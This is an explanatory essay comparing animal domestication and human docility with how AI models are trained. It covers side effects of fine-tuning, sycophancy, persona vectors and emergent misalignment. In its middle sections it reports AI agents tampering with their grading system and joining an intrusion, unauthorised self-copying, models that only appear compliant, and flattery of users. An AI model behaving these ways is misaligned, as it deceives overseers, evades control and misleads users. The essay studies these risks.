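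*Human Social Evolution* argues that people resemble other highly social mammals more than they resemble domestic animals. Human brains grew through most of the history of our genus, and shrank by about 10% only in the last 10,000 years. Dogs' brains are about 28% smaller than wolves'. Dogs also find it harder than wolves to cooperate with their own kind, whereas people cooperate unusually well. The paper proposes that music and language favoured people who could control their emotions, including calling up aggression when needed. Fifteen genes show signs of selection in both humans and dogs, but only four of them have features related to the domestication syndrome.

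Even if the hypothesis were correct, we could infer little from it about copying docile people. It concerns changes in the average human over many thousands of years, which depend on inherited variation, but buyers would need to know how docile people living today differ from everyone else. If human ancestors became both calmer and flatter-faced, it would not follow that calm people now have flatter faces than their neighbours.

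The research suggests that buyers would need to distinguish reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with other primates, humans show little reactive aggression but a lot of proactive aggression. A buyer who chose people because they rarely lost their tempers might still choose some who could calmly plan to hurt someone.

### Personality and obedience

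Docility in people seems to involve more fear than tameness in foxes does. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson reports that the five-factor model of personality groups docility with submissiveness and dependence under a heading called passivity. Passivity is associated most strongly with neuroticism, and also with higher agreeableness and lower openness. If that is right, selecting docile people would tend to select anxious ones, whereas breeding foxes for tameness made them less afraid. Hanson gives no correlations, so this indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

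The best-known tests of obedience are Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) studied people who had taken part in a French version staged as a television game show. Each participant asked 27 questions of an accomplice posing as a contestant and punished wrong answers with shocks that appeared to rise from 20 to 460 volts. The host urged participants to continue as they heard the accomplice scream and beg to stop. In the standard version, 81% obeyed to the end.

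About eight months later, interviewers gave 66 of the participants a personality questionnaire, presented as part of an unrelated opinion poll. The more agreeable and conscientious participants had been willing to give stronger shocks. People usually value both traits in a friend or colleague, but Bègue and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that agreeable people avoid upsetting others and conscientious people follow rules. To refuse in the studio, participants would have had to break the host's rules.

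The study had only 66 participants, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. If a sample this size shows a correlation of 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. Bègue and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and conformity, which means agreeableness accounted for about 4% of the variation in conformity. They also describe an experiment on unethical requests in which standard personality measures did not distinguish the people who obeyed from those who refused.

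The situation affects obedience at least as much as personality does. Bègue and colleagues report that differences between Milgram's set-ups had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled data from 21 of these set-ups, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% of participants went to the maximum voltage. Eight features of the situation affected obedience, including how directive the experimenter was and how close the participant was to the victim.

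Some people may obey because they are afraid to confront the person in charge. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis of Milgram's set-ups that supports this. On average, about 55% of participants continued to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% when it did not. A buyer who saw only that someone followed instructions could not tell whether the person was calm or frightened. The difference matters because a frightened person might also hide mistakes or give in to a stranger who sounded confident. A measure of neuroticism would help tell the two apart.

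The earlier example can be used to estimate roughly how selecting for docility could affect obedience. Suppose docility correlates at 0.3 with the tendency to obey in a Milgram-type test, and that this tendency follows a bell curve, with people above a certain point obeying to the end. If 81% of ordinary people obey, as in the game show, about 98% of the thousand most docile people in a million would. If 44% obey, roughly the average across Milgram's set-ups, about 81% of that thousand would.

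Even in the game show, about two dozen of the thousand would refuse to continue. A buyer could identify them by staging a harmful order, then choose one to copy. But a buyer who wanted obedience above all might use the same test to screen them out.

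## Is training an AI model like breeding an animal?

A buyer of copied minds would choose among people who already exist, but AI developers have to make their models. They do this mostly by repeatedly adjusting a network's internal numbers, and then they choose among the finished versions. Choosing among versions is much like breeding, while adjusting the numbers works quite differently. Either way, scoring one trait leaves others free to change.

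### Domesticated or feral?

Much of the debate over this comparison is about whether competition will make AI selfish. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, and that the systems that spread will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown.

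In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. People often kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding, so selection has made many breeds gentle. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated while people decide which of them breed, and go feral when the animals regain that choice. By this standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. Selfishness would have a general advantage only if AI systems copied themselves and competed for resources without human control.

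Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators demand safety. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers understand it poorly. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression.

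Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. They think AI is dangerously close to an ecosystem scenario. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does affect how easy it is to control.

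Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while newer systems can write software and use the internet. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe an OpenAI evaluation of roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also cite AI systems that copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. It still shows that people control copying less completely than the word "domesticated"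 suggests.

Müller and colleagues also point out that a model has many selectors. Even if its developer selects for docility, later users may select for holding people's attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, like the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but docility could still disappear, because a later user who trains the model for something else is no longer selecting for docility.

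### Are dogs a reassuring example?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, compare training with natural selection. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that training might similarly produce an AI that doesn't want what its trainers rewarded.

Defenders of the breeding comparison answer that trainers, like breeders, choose both the behaviour they reward and the conditions in which it occurs. People selected dogs for behaving well around people, and most dogs do. It would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, likewise considers AI development more like breeding domestic animals than evolution in the wild.

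Dogs are only partly reassuring as a precedent for training AI. People have domesticated very few species, and domesticating dogs took thousands of years. A good companion might also become dangerous if it were far more intelligent than its owners. For example, a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with others who played with it more.

A more serious objection is that AI will face conditions far from those of its training. Humans evolved a taste for rich food when food was scarce, and the same taste now makes many people ill. An assistant that behaves well when it can only answer questions may behave differently when it controls money or weapons. Nobody can realistically test how an assistant would act if it had the power to overthrow its makers, because a convincing test would have to give it that power or fool it into believing it was that powerful.

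This is a good reason to doubt that dogs tell us much about very powerful AI. It doesn't make natural selection the better comparison, though, because breeders have the same problem on a smaller scale, as with the hens selected in battery cages.

Tests can also miss rare faults under familiar conditions. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its visible behaviour, or "phenotype", which makes rare but catastrophic failures harder to detect. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

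In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders selected dogs by their visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He accepts that AI engineering may be returning to that approach, and that it carries some risk. The risk is probably larger for AI, because a fault in a popular model is present in millions of conversations at once, while a rare fault in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its descendants.

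### Getting the wanted trait and getting others with it

Most of these authors ask whether selection will produce the trait people want, which is a separate question from whether it will have side effects. Belyaev's foxes did become tame, but biologists still dispute what else the selection changed. Similarly, training might make a model reliably compliant but worse at noticing a user's mistakes. Or it might fail to make the model compliant and change nothing else.

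Boudry and Friederich mention in passing that some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They use the example to show that breeders worked without understanding the mechanisms, but the toxicity was also a side effect that nobody had selected for.

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that people select AI for submissiveness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), not dominance. He worries that such systems will confirm users' false beliefs. Drexler has a similar worry about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want.

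Sycophancy may not be a side effect, however. If the people who score a model's answers prefer flattering ones, they are selecting for flattery directly, whether or not they realise it. A breeder trying to select for tameness would make the same mistake by favouring cubs with white faces. To call sycophancy a side effect of training for compliance, we would need to see it increase when the scoring did not favour it.

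### How gradient descent works

A language model is a network of calculations that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. Trainers give the network examples and calculate its loss, a number that is high when its predictions are poor.

Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. For every weight, a computer calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

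new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight decreases by 0.02. The computer repeats this with new examples many thousands of times.

Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it for the behaviour they want. In one form of fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score for a whole answer is a bit like a score for a whole fox, because it doesn't identify which part was good. But the computer uses that score to calculate a change to every weight in the model.

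A breeder gets much less information. The glove test shows which foxes are calm but not which gene variants made them calm, so the breeder has to mate calm foxes, each of which passes on half its genes, and see what happens. Drexler adds that an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations, while even a poor intermediate version of a network helps show which way to adjust it.

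Some researchers describe gradient descent as selection inside a single network. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), a network starts with many different patterns of weights, and training strengthens the ones that reduce error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) makes the same comparison but stresses that the process is strongly directed. This is selection only in a loose sense, because the patterns have no offspring. The computer also calculates which way each weight should move, while a breeder has to work with whatever variation the animals already have.

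AI models also pass on what they learn. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the work on evolvable AI took place, notes that evolving AI could inherit "acquired" traits, which organisms generally can't. Every copy of a fine-tuned model has the effects of the fine-tuning, whereas a fox's cubs don't inherit the tameness it gains from being handled. Darwin explained drooping ears as an inherited effect of disuse, and that kind of inheritance fits AI models better than animals.

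### Why behaviour that nobody scores can change

A network does not keep a separate set of weights for each behaviour. A simplified example with only three weights shows what follows from this. Suppose one weight, s, affects both how agreeable a model is and how confident it sounds, while weights a and c each affect only one of these:

agreeableness = 3s + 4a

confidence = 3s + 4c

The trainers reward only agreeableness. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent increases s by 0.03 and a by 0.04, and does not change c. Agreeableness increases by 0.25 (3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04). Confidence also increases, by 0.09 (3 × 0.03), although the trainers did not score it.

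For a small step in a network of any size, the rule is:

change in the unscored behaviour = η × the sum, over all weights, of (effect on the scored behaviour × effect on the unscored one)

This sum plays the same role as the genetic covariance in the breeder's equation. When the scored behaviour increases, the unscored one increases if the sum is positive, decreases if it is negative, and stays almost unchanged over a small step if it is zero. Like the breeder's equation, the rule is reliable only in the short term, because the effects of the weights change as training goes on.

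Trainers who also measure confidence can avoid the side effect by giving up 13% of the improvement in agreeableness. If they increase s by only 0.0192, increase a by 0.04 and reduce c by 0.0144, confidence stays the same and agreeableness still increases by about 0.22. Breeders can make a similar trade by selecting on two traits at once, but only if some of their animals have the right combination of genes. As with copied minds, this works only for traits that someone has measured.

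In a real model, behaviours share weights partly because they share internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for ideas such as "the user is upset" or "this request is dangerous". The same representation may affect a model's tone, whether it refuses a request, and its assessment of whether a claim is true. If training changes how the model represents an upset user, all three could change.

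Behaviours can also be linked because they appear together in the training text. Drexler points out that language models learn from many examples of people pursuing goals, seeking power and trying to stay alive, and can reproduce these patterns in contexts that prompt them. The same should apply to compliance. If obedient people in books and online discussions are often timid or uncritical, a model trained to be obedient may pick up some of those traits too.

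In a model, the links between obedience and other traits depend on how people write about obedience, so they may differ from the links in real people. If a personality study found that docile people are anxious, we still wouldn't know whether a docile model behaves anxiously. That might depend more on stories about cheerful, obedient robots.

### Choosing among finished versions

Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in tests. This is closer to breeding, because they judge whole models by their behaviour and keep some of them. The table compares it with gradient descent and with breeding:

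| | Breeding | Gradient descent | Choosing among versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Animals with different genes | Weights within one network | Models from different training runs |
| What people score | An animal's behaviour or appearance | Individual predictions or answers | A model's results across many tests |
| How the change happens | Chosen animals have young, which mix their parents' genes | A calculation adjusts the weights slightly | Developers copy the winner and drop the rest |
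| What ties traits together | Shared or neighbouring genes, and development | Shared representations, and patterns in the training text | Any traits that go together among the candidates |

Because developers copy the winner exactly, the phenotypic correlation is the relevant one, as it was for a buyer of human minds. Suppose developers release the most compliant of 20 versions. If compliance follows a bell curve, the winner will be about 1.9 standard deviations more compliant than average. If compliance has a correlation of 0.3 with gullibility among the versions, the winner will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more gullible. The shift is modest if the versions are nearly alike, as they may well be when they come from the same starting model. It could add up if developers build each new model from the last winner and select again.

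Selection can also favour AI models that only look compliant. In Lo and Zhao's theoretical model, selection favours genuine compliance only when the penalty for apparent selfishness is moderate (in one example, a loss of about 12% to 56% of a system's copies). Evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, so heavier penalties favour systems that put effort into appearing compliant.

### What carries over from the foxes

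The biological mechanisms do not carry over to AI models, which have no neural crest cells, adrenal glands or cortisol. Even if we proved that tameness causes white patches in foxes, we would not know which behaviours change in a compliant model. Gradient descent also has no direct counterpart to genetic drift in a small herd, but chance still affects the result, because training runs that start from different random weights or use the examples in a different order can produce different models.

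The need for proper comparisons does carry over from breeding to training, and AI developers can make them much more easily than Belyaev could. They can keep an exact copy of the model from before fine-tuning. They can fine-tune a second copy on neutral examples, to find out which changes any further training would cause, and a third to be disagreeable, much as the institute bred an aggressive line. They can also repeat each run several times, whereas repeating Belyaev's experiment would take decades.

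## What else changes when AI models are trained to be agreeable or compliant?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports the closest parallel to Belyaev's experiment. The researchers fine-tuned five language models, from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound friendlier and then counted their mistakes. For training data, they took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. Human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer after training.

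Before this training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised them on average by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst combinations of model and question.

The context of a question also affected how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, even without suggesting an answer, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

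The extra agreement with false beliefs may not be entirely a side effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies, which ask for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from validating a false claim, but the training rewarded something close to agreement. The errors on plain questions are better evidence of a side effect, because those questions contained no feelings or opinions to validate.

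### Did warmth cause the errors?

Ibrahim's team tested several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

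In the most informative control, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that the warm style, rather than training on these conversations in general, made the warm models less accurate.

The cold models play much the same role as the institute's aggressive foxes, and neither can replace an unselected line. Their concise, direct answers might improve accuracy enough to hide damage from the training itself. The missing comparison is a model trained on the same conversations in their original style.

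Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made that comparison with three models of about 8 billion weights each. They trained one copy of each model on 15,870 conversations in their original style and another on warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed by nearly the same amount in both:

| Test | Original style | Warm style |
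|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

This is good evidence that further training can make small models less accurate even if nobody changes their tone. It doesn't overturn the earlier study, because Shi's team used about ten times as many conversations and no large models. Training on that many old chat logs may reduce accuracy so much that any effect of warmth is hard to see. Running the original-style control on the larger models with the smaller dataset would help settle the question.

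Shi's experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy. On its sycophancy test, the three models gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time before any extra training, so that rate could hardly rise.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warm training does make models less honest. It used 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. This time, warm training left trivia scores and resistance to common misconceptions almost unchanged. But honesty fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22%, and from 68% to 55%, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Models trained to match their tone to the task were more honest than the warm models in every case, partly because their examples included firm replies to mistaken users, which trained this behavior directly.

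### How human approval can reward agreement

Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model agree with users' errors more often. For a small amount of training, their result is approximately:

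change in agreement = β × p × (1 − p) × gap

- β is the strength of the training.
- p is the share of the model's answers that agreed with the user's error before training.
- The gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user.

Suppose a model agrees with an error 20% of the time (p = 0.2), agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, and β is 0.2. Agreement increases by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.6 percentage points. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the increase would be 0.1 points, because training, like breeding, depends on existing variation.

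The product of the last three terms is the covariance between agreement and reward, so the formula closely resembles the one for a correlated response. But it gives the same result whether people like agreement itself or like a friendly tone that agreeing answers happen to have, and increased agreement would be a side effect only in the second case.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and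 fell on the others. Training on approval can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on what people reward.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

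OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This is a plausible explanation, but the company didn't publish results for models trained with each change separately, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, the ratings also selected for sycophancy directly.

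OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The model did well on the other tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but their approval was a poor check because the model had just been trained to win user approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### How sycophantic are newer models?

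Agreeing with a user can be appropriate, just as a dog that follows a pointing hand often finds the food. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

The team first examined three collections of human preferences. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, which sampled people in five countries, the difference was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, while people in the five-country data slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How much people favour flattery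 evidently depends a great deal on where the ratings come from.

Bhattacharjee's team also ran an experiment resembling breeding in two directions. The team chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. For each value, it trained one copy of a small model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. For comparison, it also used a neutral judge. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models rewarded for the values, 37.9% with the neutral judge and 36.9% in models rewarded for the opposites.

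The gap between the two directions was only 3 points, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. When the team chose 20 values at random instead, the gaps went in both directions. Some of the effect was direct selection. For example, under the scoring guide for "social harmony", the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

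Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the average rate by 7 percentage points, with increases of 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The models agreed inappropriately more than twice as often with users who seemed closed to disagreement as with users who seemed open to it.

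The test used invented users and questions designed to elicit agreement, so these aren't the rates people would see in ordinary use. Still, the range shows that developers can make a useful assistant that doesn't often agree with users' errors.

### Finding a personality trait inside a model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, a method of finding personality traits in a model's internal activity. At each step of its calculations, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains how the method starts from a written description of a trait. Researchers record the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

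persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activity lies in that direction. They can also strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activity, or weaken it by subtracting one. Subtraction can counteract an unwanted change caused by fine-tuning, without retraining the model.

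Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the Anthropic work also found that training a model on narrow material could shift its persona broadly. Researchers can sometimes predict such a shift. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes 20 sets of training examples, on four subjects at five levels of wrongness. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers passed the examples through an ordinary model and measured its activity along eight trait directions. Within each subject, the more wrong the examples were, the more activity they generally produced in the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness.

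The prediction worked less well across subjects. With all 20 sets pooled, the dishonesty measure had almost no correlation (0.05) with how badly the trained models behaved. The correlations for overconfidence (0.55) and manipulativeness (0.78) were higher. The subjects started from different levels of measured dishonesty, so pooling them hid the pattern within each one. In Gulevich's blood glucose comparison, pooling fox lines could do the opposite and create a correlation that no single line had.

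### Is this like a genetic correlation?

Two trait directions can overlap, much as two traits can share genetic influences. Researchers measure the overlap with the cosine of the angle between the directions. Like a genetic correlation, the cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and when it is positive, pushing the model's activity towards one trait also moves it towards the other.

In *PERSONA* (2026), pushing a model towards nervousness changed its carelessness about 18% as much as its nervousness. A breeder who selected on one of two equally heritable traits with a genetic correlation of 0.18 would see the same ratio, measured in standard deviations.

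Some overlaps are hard to remove. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlap between the directions for different personality traits, including agreeableness and openness. Making all the directions fully independent made them much less effective at controlling the traits, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. This is a little like the difference between linkage, which breeders can eventually break up, and pleiotropy, which they can't remove without losing part of the trait they want.

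The comparison between cosines and genetic correlations is limited because a cosine describes directions in one model, while a genetic correlation describes variation among many animals. Training can also change a model in ways no one has measured. Training for agreeableness could therefore affect honesty even if the cosine between agreeableness and dishonesty is low.

Researchers have partly separated warmth from compliance with harmful requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. It proposes that ordinary warmth training weakens safety when a model's internal directions for warmth and compliance overlap. Before training, the overlap was high in Llama-3.1-8B but low in Mistral and Qwen, so a side effect in one model may be weak or absent in another.

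### When narrow training spreads

In the best-known example of an unexpected change from fine-tuning, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at about 20%, up from zero. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

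In the experiment's training examples, users wanted working code but received something harmful without being told, so the training did not select for compliance. The experiment shows that narrow training can change a model broadly, but it does not show that training a model to be obedient would make it harmful.

Betley's team used two main controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. Models also did not become misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

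A later replication casts doubt on the second control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 6.6% of the time on average, compared with 3.4% for models trained on the original insecure code. The rates are too uncertain to show that the classroom version was worse, but it didn't protect these models.

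Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so bad advice doesn't cause misalignment merely by undoing that training.

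### One harmful persona, or similar questions?

Wang's team, at OpenAI, thinks the bad examples activate a harmful character that the model learned from its original training text. To look for it, the researchers used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, then searched for those that became more active after training on the bad examples. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

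Wang and colleagues altered a possible shared cause and saw the behaviour change, which is the kind of evidence fox researchers would like to have for pleiotropy.

Li and colleagues doubt that a single character explains the whole effect. They used the model's internal activity before training to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the harmful training examples. The closer a question was to those examples, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that a model's activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

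The form of the examples mattered too. When Li's team wrote the same content both as requests for advice and as code, the code examples led to roughly half the rate of misaligned answers on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar between models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

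These results make a single, universal "evil" direction unlikely. A harmful persona could still be part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by altering one feature, and Li's team studied other models. Both explanations could be partly right if bad examples activate a harmful persona mainly in situations similar to those examples.

The change can also be easy to reverse. Wang's team used about 200 harmless examples to restore good behaviour after insecure-code training. Instructing a model to show the unwanted trait during training can also make it less likely to show the trait later, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that problems can remain in particular contexts even when a model passes the usual tests. Similarly, a breeder who tests a fox's temperament only in its cage could miss problems that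 appear elsewhere.

### Training for helpfulness and deference

Training a model to be helpful resembles training it to comply. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that such training can weaken the compassion for animals that models learned earlier, and that the loss depends on the domain, so the content of the training examples may matter as well as helpfulness itself. For example, helpful answers about cooking or farming might teach a model to treat animals as food or products, which would be a direct effect of the content.

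*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tested the opposite direction. Models trained on documents about compassion for animals deferred less to human users than models trained on documents about urban density. Together these studies suggest that, in some models, increasing deference may reduce compassion for animals, and vice versa. However, helpfulness and deference are different traits, and the training materials differed.

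Whether lower deference is good depends on what else the model has learned. A less deferential model might keep good values when later training pushes it towards worse ones, but it would also be harder to correct if its values were bad.

Other expected side effects have been small. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers also made its stated confidence less accurate. Despite the title, the standard measure of this error rose by only 0.006, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The test used ordinary exam questions, so the model might still be overconfident when it agrees with a user's mistake.

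*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studied a different kind of caution, risk aversion. Training for it made every model more inclined toward short-term rewards but had only minor effects on most other measures, including power-seeking. Like Belyaev's foxes, the models changed in some ways that weren't selected for.

Compliance could cause more harm when a model can take actions as well as answer questions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the reward that teaches a model to agree with people also teaches it to go ahead with tasks when it should stop. This is plausible because people may prefer a finished task to a warning, but the paper reports no experiment. Researchers could test the claim by rewarding agreement only in conversation, then checking whether the model also becomes more willing to carry out unsafe tasks.

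Training a model not to give in to users can have side effects too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such a model may fail to change its answer when a user has good evidence. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer would reward stubbornness, so the test has to include cases where the user is right.

### Could a narrow rule change a model's character?

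Anthropic considers possible broad side effects when it trains its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, states that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

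This is a reason to worry about training for strict obedience. A model that learns to follow a rule even when doing so hurts the user may learn something general about whose interests matter. But Anthropic's example is a prediction, and the experiments on emergent misalignment support it only indirectly, because researchers trained those models on harmful answers, while a rule about professional help usually produces harmless ones.

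Anthropic responds by explaining the reasons for the behaviour it wants. *Claude’s new constitution* argues that a model that understands those reasons will handle new situations better than one that follows rules mechanically, though it accepts that firm rules can make a model more predictable. Researchers could compare the two approaches by training one copy of a model on a rule alone and another on the same rule with its reasons, then testing both in situations where following the rule would hurt the user.
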